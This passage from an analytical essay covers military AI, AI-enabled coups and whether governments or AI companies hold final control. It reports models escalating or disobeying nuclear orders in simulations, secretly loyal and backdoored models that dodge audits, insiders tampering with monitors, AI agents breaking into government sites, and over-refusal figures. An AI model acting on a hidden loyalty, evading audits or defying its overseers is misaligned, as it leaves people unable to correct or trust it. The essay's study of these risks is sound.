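Chinese companies make 90% of the commercial drones sold in the United States and over 80% of those sold worldwide, according to Steckler. American manufacturers also depend on China for batteries. The United States and its allies still lead in the processors that run AI on board, such as Nvidia's Jetson, which has been found in both Russian and Ukrainian drones. But each drone needs more of the simpler chips that control flight and communications, and China is on course to dominate that market.

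Replacing Chinese parts is expensive. One manufacturer said drones cost "literally 100 times" more to build in the United States, where rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. Ukraine still relies on Chinese parts too, even though a Ukrainian company, working with a British partner, won the first phase of the Pentagon's drone competition. China could therefore slow other countries' drone production by withholding parts.

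Steckler identifies eight kinds of barrier to military AI. Besides parts, they are technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, testing, fitting new systems into units, and human oversight. The army took 12 years to replace its fitness test, and Steckler expects changing how it fights to be harder. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months under its Replicator programme. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered hundreds of drones. Most were a model that costs about $100,000 and had performed poorly in Ukraine.

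Armed forces do sometimes adopt new weapons quickly. SpektreWorks, a company that may have only 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to make a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler concludes that a total war with a country like China would remove most of the barriers to fast adoption, but not the shortage of factories and non-Chinese parts.

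Some barriers also protect people. Realistic tests can reveal that a drone attacks the wrong vehicles or that an enemy can take it over. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Torges fears losing human oversight, the last barrier on Steckler's list. Steckler wants the military to keep testing and oversight but modernise them. He doubts commanders will soon give up their authority to approve force, though he says a much larger and faster war could change this.

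His estimates of technical progress may prove too slow, since AI systems have improved very quickly in 2026. But even with better models, countries would still have to build factories, train units and rewrite rules of engagement. That work is slow, which gives governments some years to add safeguards, unless a major war comes first.

### AI in decisions before anyone fires

AI office software has spread much faster than autonomous drones, although Torges describes automation as starting with weapons and moving up the chain of command. The Pentagon's internal AI platform reached 1.7 million active users in about six months, more than 42% of the defence workforce, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). Those users had built 100,000 custom AI agents. AI is therefore changing headquarters work while people still operate the weapons. A soldier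 can still refuse an order, but may have to judge it from information that an AI system selected or wrote.

The war with Iran in 2026 showed how AI speeds up targeting. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's Claude built into it. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the system generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An official quoted by Steckler said that older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000.

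An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls rubber-stamping. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Oliverio reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. More staff could help. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If each check took ten minutes, five officers on 12-hour shifts could handle that number, while 5,000 targets a day would require about 70 officers. The officers would also need their own sources of information, because rereading the AI's summary would not show them what it left out.

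During the same war, an AI error nearly led to a clash with China, although no autonomous weapon was involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the sequence of events. An analyst at Special Operations Command used a chatbot to analyse intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

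Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board and seize the ship when officials checked the report more closely and found the error. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

People at every level had the power to stop this operation, but for most of it they had no reason to. The boarding party would have been following what looked like a lawful order based on an official report. Unlike Petrov, who knew his warning system was untested, they had no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The format made the chatbot's guess look like the work of trained analysts. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets or escalation even when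 a human is formally in control. If officers had been required to label AI-written findings and trace them to their sources, the error might have been caught earlier, and they could have kept using the tool.

Someone who controlled the software that writes an army's reports might mislead officers into attacking a chosen target without giving them an order. Authenticating orders would not catch this, because the orders would come from the proper commanders.

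### Arms control over human command

The Chinese ship also shows why a state gains when its rivals keep people in their chains of command, even if it would prefer to automate its own forces. Someone may doubt a false alarm before a rival's forces attack, and a hacker or a reckless leader would find it harder to start a war.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that enemies can both gain from limiting a conflict. It cites experiments in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a later set of simulations with 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Developers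 have since replaced these models, and a simulated war has no real victims, so the results are poor evidence of what a current military system would do. They still give a government reason to care which AI systems its rival has put in charge.

The United States and China have agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats this as only a starting point. AI Frontiers finds that armed forces are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, so the two countries gave up fairly little. Giving up automated command of drones or ships would be harder, because speed could win battles there.

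That raises the temptation to cheat. Suppose secret automation is worth *a* to a state, which loses *L* if its rival finds out and automates too. If *d* is the probability that the rival finds out, cheating fails to pay only when

*d* > *a* / *L*

If the loss is five times the gain, a detection rate just above 20% is enough to deter a state that weighs only gain and loss. If the loss only equals the gain, no detection rate is enough.

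Nuclear inspectors could often detect violations by physical measurement. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, and methods for looking inside a model cannot yet settle disputes between experts. They also note that AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

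Human command of automated weapons is especially hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval may have the same hardware as one that doesn't, and engineers could change the setting an hour after inspectors left. Inspectors who studied the software closely enough to be sure might also learn how to hack it, so few armies would let them. Even nuclear arms control, which has better tools for verification, has weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

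Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits. States could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. They might explain their approval procedures, invite observers to exercises or set up a hotline for incidents with autonomous weapons. Inspectors could also count operators. The 50,000 pilots Ukraine added in one year needed training centres and equipment, which are hard to hide. A country with a million drones and a few hundred operators could not credibly claim that a person approved each attack. But the count would not show whether operators made real decisions or just approved whatever the software proposed.

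## Whose orders AI systems follow

If no person approves each attack, a commander's power depends on how the software responds to orders. Soldiers who receive conflicting orders each decide whom to obey, whereas an AI system responds as it was trained to, intentionally or not, and thousands of drones running the same model will probably respond the same way.

### Five kinds of obedience

Suppose an elected president is about to lose a vote in parliament that would remove them from office, and orders armed drones to surround the building. The result depends on whom the drones obey:

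- Obedience to the user means that the system does what the person operating it asks. If a crew operates the drones, the president has to win over the crew. If the president can instruct the drones directly, they go.
- Obedience to the developer means that the rules a company trained into the system override everyone else's instructions. The drones stay away if the company has ruled out such missions, but it could also rule out missions that the law allows.
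- Obedience to one leader means that the system does what a particular person orders, regardless of the law or other officials. If that person is the president, the drones surround parliament. When the arrangement is open, this is singular loyalty.
- Obedience to the law means that the system follows orders from people with legal authority and refuses unlawful ones. The drones refuse if they recognise that the order is unlawful.
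- Independent judgement means that the system does what its own values favour. The drones might protect the vote, or they might act against a parliament that they judged to be harmful.

Real systems mix these rules. A commercial chatbot, for instance, does what its user asks within limits its developer has chosen. The mixture matters when the rules conflict, as when the president is the drones' lawful commander but gives them an unlawful order. If the drones obey only the president and are strong enough to hold the capital, then *k*, the number of people who have to agree, falls to one.

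A careful president could also get around the rule that drones must obey the law. They could say that gunmen have entered the chamber and order the drones to seal the exits, which might be a lawful police operation. Drones that get all their information from headquarters couldn't check the story as a human officer could, by calling a colleague inside the building.

### How AI could remove the obstacles to a coup

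*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a few people could exploit this obedience. It considers AI systems that surpass top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such systems would weaken three obstacles that plotters face today.

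The first obstacle to a coup is the need for supporters, and singular loyalty removes it by letting plotters use machines instead. This danger can arise even if nobody is planning a coup when the machines are introduced. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority, so the robots will follow illegal orders in some situations.

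Plotters also have to avoid discovery. An AI system with a secret loyalty covertly serves someone other than its apparent user or owner. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies, especially once AI systems do most of the research there. A chief executive could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation could do the same to the one after it. By the time an army inspected a model, the loyalty might be several generations old, and the systems that helped build the model would also have worked to get it through the inspection.

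Finally, plotters face opponents with similar resources. This obstacle disappears if a few people have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else has. Rising costs or a government merger could leave only one or two leading projects. Within a project, executives could restrict the best models on security grounds and replace the researchers who used to work with those models. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. In that case, a project a few months ahead could have far better AI than its rivals.

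The three advantages reinforce each other. Openly loyal AI engineers could build secret loyalties into later systems, and a secretly loyal model could perform badly for everyone except its master.

| Route to power | How it would work | Main rule proposed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI openly obeys one person, who orders a coup | No individual may direct enough military AI to stage a coup |
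| Secret loyalty | Machines that passed inspection obey a hidden master | Armies use AI from several independent developers |
| Hacking | Someone with far better AI disables some machines and seizes others | Defenders use the best hacking models to fix critical systems before wide release |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories make weapons before anyone can react | Several government bodies oversee AI weapons development |
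| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | AI provides strategy, propaganda and surveillance | Government AI may not serve a party, and many people get access to strategic advice |

The last route doesn't require automated weapons. In one scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has already succeeded. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, this would be more effective than capturing a radio station.

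Davidson and colleagues also propose technical safeguards. Developers would train models to refuse to help with coups. They would also keep records of how people use the models and let outside auditors examine the training data and code. Different teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review the code, so that no executive acting alone could build a loyalty into a model. Companies would also avoid making the versions without safety limits that some staff now use for research.

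A leader who wanted power could try to remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot rewrite its contract with a supplier without the supplier's agreement, and that many potential plotters would act only if an easy opportunity appeared. The first reply is weaker, because a government willing to overthrow parliament may also be willing to break a contract.

### Premises and objections

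The argument depends on five premises:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and experts.
2. Armies and governments deploy it before they have made its command rules safe.
3. A small group controls whom it obeys, or has far better AI than everyone else.
4. Other people and their machines fail to stop that group in time.
5. Somebody in that position tries to seize power.

A coup by secret build-up doesn't need the second premise, since the plotters would make their own weapons. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many people would try.

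The fourth premise came up in AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview. The host, Daniel Filan, said that someone with two-thirds of an army ought to beat someone with one-third. Davidson answered that the larger group may not know it is larger. Past coups have needed very few troops: 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. Davidson thinks 10% of the machines could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

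This answer depends on what the 90% do. Inaction would leave the loyal 10% unopposed, though designers might think it the safest choice. Machines that automatically defended parliament could defeat the 10%, but they would have to recognise an attack on parliament, and a plotter might trick them into fighting the wrong side. Keeping human forces in reserve would avoid some of this difficulty but would mean automating more slowly.

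Exclusive access looks less likely after 2026. Several companies build models of similar ability, and open-weight models trail the best public ones by months. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that only four groups trained models near the frontier between 2000 and 2020, and that more than 20 have done so since. But if AI research speeds up as much as Davidson thinks possible, a lead of a few months would matter far more. Singular loyalty also doesn't require exclusive access, since a president could demand it from an army whose AI was no better than anyone else's.

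Armies are cautious buyers, and Steckler's evidence suggests they automate slowly. Davidson and colleagues agree that armies will test their systems and that this scrutiny will push designers towards systems that obey the law. Their case for the second premise therefore relies largely on war or another emergency, when a general may accept a badly tested system to avoid losing. On AXRP, Davidson added that current American law might allow robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. American soldiers, by contrast, strongly oppose breaking the law.

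Plotters would also risk losing power to the machines later, if the machines were misaligned. They could not easily ask other people to help supervise the machines, because most people would oppose the plot. A careful plotter should worry about this risk, but an overconfident one might ignore it.

The warning could make things worse, because a president who believed it might put allies in charge of AI companies before a rival could. Davidson and colleagues hope that leaders will support limits on everyone because none of them can be sure of being the one who seizes power. That reasoning is persuasive for legislators and for companies that are behind, but much less so for a sitting president or the head of the leading company, who already know they are better placed than others to seize power.

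### Hiding a loyalty and finding it

A public model has already shown mild, undisclosed favouritism. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some political questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended. The behaviour apparently arose from the model's information about who built it. The case shows that such behaviour can reach millions of users, but that users can discover it quickly when nobody has tried to hide it.

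In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to secretly favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

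Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone, using five techniques. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model. Each figure comes from only 30 answers, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

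False alarms were a problem too. When an automated auditor was given both the politician's name and the trigger, it flagged the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But it also flagged loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before loyalty training. Auditors therefore need a model without loyalty training, or another politician's name, for comparison.

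An auditor could look for a hidden loyalty in an AI system by testing every plausible master with every plausible trigger. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, the search would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search too expensive. A government might well pay for it before automating its army, but it would find the loyalty only if the search included the right pair.

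Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 conversations and asked another AI model to rate how worrying each conversation was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that in other experiments, traits passed from one model to another through data that looked innocent, even after filtering.

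Auditors do better with some other hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58% using the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

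The average covers a wide range. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped very little with models that had learned from examples and then had the stronger training against confession. Tools that examine a model's internal workings, which Lamerton and Roger hoped would do better, helped mainly with the easier models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that one such tool's success varied substantially with how researchers had planted a behaviour, even when the behaviour was equally strong. Success in detecting a loyalty that researchers planted may therefore be weak evidence that a tool would detect one planted by a skilled attacker.

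*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from Forethought, the institute where Davidson works, is more optimistic. It says that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty today by talking to the system. The two views are compatible if they concern different kinds of loyalty. Davidson and colleagues mean a system that looks for ways to help its master in any situation, which gives auditors many chances to notice, while Lamerton and Roger built a narrow loyalty that stays inactive in almost all situations.

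A coup might need only a narrow behavior, though, such as a drone obeying a stranger after receiving a secret signal. The drone would not need any strategy of its own. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. It worked every time after a small fraction of the training needed to instill the loyalty. In this respect, the weapons may be easier to compromise than the advisers.

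Employees have the best opportunity to defeat an audit. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that insiders have legitimate access to the systems and data used in training. They could also tamper with the AI models that auditors use as monitors. This strengthens the case for auditors who bring their own tools and for logs that no single executive can alter.

### What current models refuse

Most people who wanted AI to help them take power would start by asking a model they could already use. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on historical methods of authoritarian rule, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as one for a system to identify protest organisers by their faces. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

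The differences almost vanished when Hall hid the purpose in software. All five models made nearly every small change he asked for, even when the surrounding code was plainly for repression. For instance, GPT-5.4 fixed a fault in a social credit database. Opus 4.6 refused once, when the code was for finding and targeting dissidents. Other AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human judgements, but scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A government building a surveillance system would divide the work into thousands of such tasks anyway, so it would not need to trick the model.

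*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond to requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, when the request names no harmful method. The models refused 3.1% of requests to help the user gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. They refused 41.3% of requests when the power would come from a whole society, compared with 13.8% when it would come from one person.

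More refusals would not always be better, since taking a rival's job or a competitor's licence can be fair. But the models gave some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. They refused powerful users about as often as less powerful ones, although the same request may be much more dangerous from a dominant figure than from a newcomer. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models may respond differently with it on.

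A model that resists dictators may also be unhelpful to people living under them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) measured how often models helped users get around rules. When the rule came from an illegitimate authority, Grok 4 helped 70% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 helped 54%, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning helped 17%. GPT-5.4 had resisted all of Hall's direct requests, while Grok 4 had granted half of them. Some models may refuse more readily than others, whoever is asking.

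### Developers' rules and the law

Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic's rules say its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's say its models should not erode civic participation.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials could refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. The Model Spec also tells models not to take it upon themselves to enforce the law. For high-stakes uses, Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to be more active and alert independent people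 if anyone asks for help with a coup.

In the test case, drones that followed either document should refuse to surround parliament. Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgement of what is legitimate, which may help with a plot that no rule covers but makes the model harder to predict. Both companies can rewrite their documents, and either could train a separate model with different rules for an army. Hall's results also show that a model can depart far from its published rules when the request is a piece of code.

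In 2025, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed "law-following AI". As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it, designers should build AI agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee who commits a crime for an employer remains responsible for it, so employers cannot simply pass their crimes to their staff. That protection would be lost if employers could use fully obedient machines instead.

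This standard has an advantage over a company's rules because legislatures and courts decide what the law is. But much of the law depends on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts that are harmless when people do them become harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, an official may lawfully read one citizen's public posts, but a system that read everyone's posts every day could find most of a government's opponents.

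Leaders can also take power without breaking the law. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described how heads of state have filled courts and legislatures with loyalists and then changed the rules. He gave Venezuela as the best example of the whole process. An AI system that followed the law would protect parliament on the day of the vote, but it might help with every step of a takeover that began years earlier. Davidson and colleagues add that a plotter could use AI to search for a legal loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously.

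An AI system that obeys the law in a dictatorship obeys the dictator's law. Models may already apply some of that law abroad. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, used an internet address in Australia to ask models for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish criticism of the authorities and 14% about countries that don't. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not one against the king of Thailand.

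### A veto over the government

An AI system that can refuse a president's unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one. Hall writes that models doing more and more of a government's work need good values, or they will serve whoever controls them. But Hall also writes that the same request can be ordinary administration in one place and repression in another, that the model often cannot tell which it is, and that voters chose a government, not an AI company, to make these decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar complaint in 2026, when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over American military operations.

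Mistaken refusals could be common even if the system is fairly accurate. Suppose one military order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 95% of unlawful orders and 2% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would refuse 95 unlawful ones and 1,998 lawful ones. About 95% of its refusals would therefore be wrong, and commanders would soon demand a way to switch refusals off.

The result is very different if the system checks only orders to use armed machines inside the country. If one in ten of those orders is unlawful, 84% of its refusals are right. This narrow rule also takes less power from the government, because it doesn't apply to foreign wars, taxes or ordinary policing. It would still cover the president's order against parliament.

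As in the port dispute, a refusal matters less if the government has another force to send. If the whole force runs on one model, the government has no alternative, even when the refusal is a mistake. An enemy could exploit this at the start of an invasion by convincing the machines that a coup was under way. Buying from several developers would help with both this problem and secret loyalties, but a determined president could then try an order on one system after another until one accepted it.

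Refusing is also a smaller power than acting. If drones stay on the ground, the president remains in office and the dispute is left to parliament and the courts. If they instead arrest the president to protect parliament, they take control of the dispute themselves, which would be very dangerous if they had misunderstood it. A system limited to refusing cannot stop a coup by human soldiers, but its mistakes are easier to correct.

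A legislature could hold the veto instead of the developer. It could publish a list of forbidden orders and require every military supplier to train its models to refuse them. The developer would still do the training, so the legislature would need auditors who could check for hidden exceptions. The law could also let a court overrule a mistaken refusal. Going to court would delay the government by some hours in an emergency, and a president who had already filled the courts with loyalists could get their approval to send the drones lawfully.

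## Whether a government or an AI company has the final say

A court can overrule a refusal that a company trained into its model only if the company still has to obey the court. Companies obey because the state can fine them, seize their property and arrest their executives. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a company far enough ahead in AI could escape this control. The argument has four premises:

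1. Once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months becomes an enormous lead in ability.
2. Police forces and armies come to depend on the leading company's AI, or the company keeps its best AI for itself.
3. The company can turn either position into force.
4. The government notices too late to stop it.

Cotra makes the first three explicitly. The fourth is implied, because a government that saw the danger early could send police to the data centres.

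Dependence on an AI company could grow out of ordinary self-defence. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as other people's AI can discover them, and Cotra expects people to need AI to defend against fraud, propaganda and armed drones too. If one company's AI, such as Anthropic's Claude, were far better than everyone else's, only that AI could protect people from itself. If the model obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the government's chain of command, Cotra writes, foreign double agents would in effect be running the government. A company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra calls this plausible if progress is fast enough, but doesn't predict it.

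A company has overpowered nations before. The British East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men in the early 19th century and conquered much of India with it. But it never threatened the government in London, which tightened its control over the company in stages and took over its territories in 1858. An AI company might likewise be able to coerce a weak foreign state long before it could resist its own government. Segal, who directs technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that firms could cut off weaker states' access to compute or models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

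### What the state still controls

A government can make the first premise false because AI research needs chips, electricity and staff. It can order a power company to disconnect a data centre, block deliveries of new chips, or bar foreign researchers from a project. Any of these would slow the leading company, and its competitors would catch up. The government is more likely to be unwilling to do this than unable. If it believed that China was close behind, it might protect the leading company's advantage instead of reducing it.

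Governments also choose what their armies buy, so they can avoid the kind of dependence in the second premise by using several suppliers and keeping copies of the weights. But a government can come to depend on one company without deciding to, if each agency separately picks the best product and the same company always makes it. The company could instead keep its AI private, but frontier developers spend billions of dollars a month, and with nothing to sell it would soon need investors willing to wait a long time for a return. It would more likely sell last year's model and keep the newest for its own use.

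The third premise covers two very different abilities, withholding AI and using force. A company that can withhold its AI might ground an army's drones, but police could still arrest its executives. To arrest a president, the company would need machines that it had built itself or secretly made loyal to it. Weapons factories need land, metals and deliveries, all of which a government can inspect, but hacking requires none of these. A company with superhuman hacking ability could threaten banks or power stations from its existing data centres. The government's best response would be to cut the data centres' electricity before the company disabled the systems needed to give that order.

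Most of the state's advantages therefore depend on timing. If the company needs *f* days to turn its lead into force, and the government needs *n* days to notice and *a* days to act, the company gets there first when

*f* < *n* + *a*

Faster AI research shortens *f* without making officials any faster. Suppose the government has a 30% chance each month of discovering a secret programme. If the work takes six months, the chance of discovery before it is finished is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If AI shortens the work to six weeks, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7¹·⁵, or about 41%, and the government still needs time to respond.

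Events in 2026 suggest that *n* can be anywhere from days to months. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Researchers at an independent lab, Transluce, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. These agents weren't trying to seize anything, but a government that takes months to learn of an AI agent in its own systems could easily miss a programme inside a company's systems.

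### Starlink in Ukraine

Elon Musk's SpaceX has already limited what an army could do in wartime. Its Starlink satellites have given Ukrainian forces internet access since shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones needed Starlink to reach their targets, but it had no coverage there. Musk refused an urgent request to activate it, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

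The biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched the coverage off during the attack, then corrected this to say it had never been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown over part of the front during a Ukrainian counteroffensive the same month. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Ukraine had no legal authority over SpaceX and no suitable alternative satellites, so Musk's refusal to turn on Starlink coverage was final. The American government was in a stronger position. Musk said in 2023 that he would have turned on the coverage if President Biden had ordered him to. The Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under contract that year, so the terms no longer depended only on Musk's judgment. But the American government never gave the order, so SpaceX's power over a foreign army is weak evidence of what would have happened if the company had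 defied its own government.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The American government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, though it had begun the month with a gentler approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted. The executive order also specified that it must not be read as authorising any mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the executive order could not lawfully have created one anyway without support from a statute.

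Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it complied that day by turning both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow flaw.

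Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, reported the flaw. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the episode is even stronger evidence of the government's power, because officials shut down a leading product over something customers could already get elsewhere.

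*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two legal powers Commerce relied on. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls two parts of the government's reasoning novel. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive,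 but Anthropic negotiated.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable was back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter saying that Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

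Anthropic yielded first and gave up more. The government got its shutdown within hours, without involving a judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it either. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

However, several things that made Anthropic easy to control might not be true of a much stronger company. Anthropic was selling its models to the public, so it lost customers at once under a rule about foreign users. A company that kept its best model for internal use by a mostly American staff would have lost far less. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Fortune (2026) put above $900 billion, and few investors would buy into a company that was defying the Commerce Department.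 The government could also manage without Fable for 19 days. If its police and cyber defences had run on Fable, officials would have had to worry about disabling them.

Foreign governments had no say, although their citizens lost access too. Some European lawmakers said the episode proved that Washington had a "kill switch" and that Europe needed its own AI.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI restricted a model at the government's request before anyone used a legal power against it. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked an AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected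 them to approve each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

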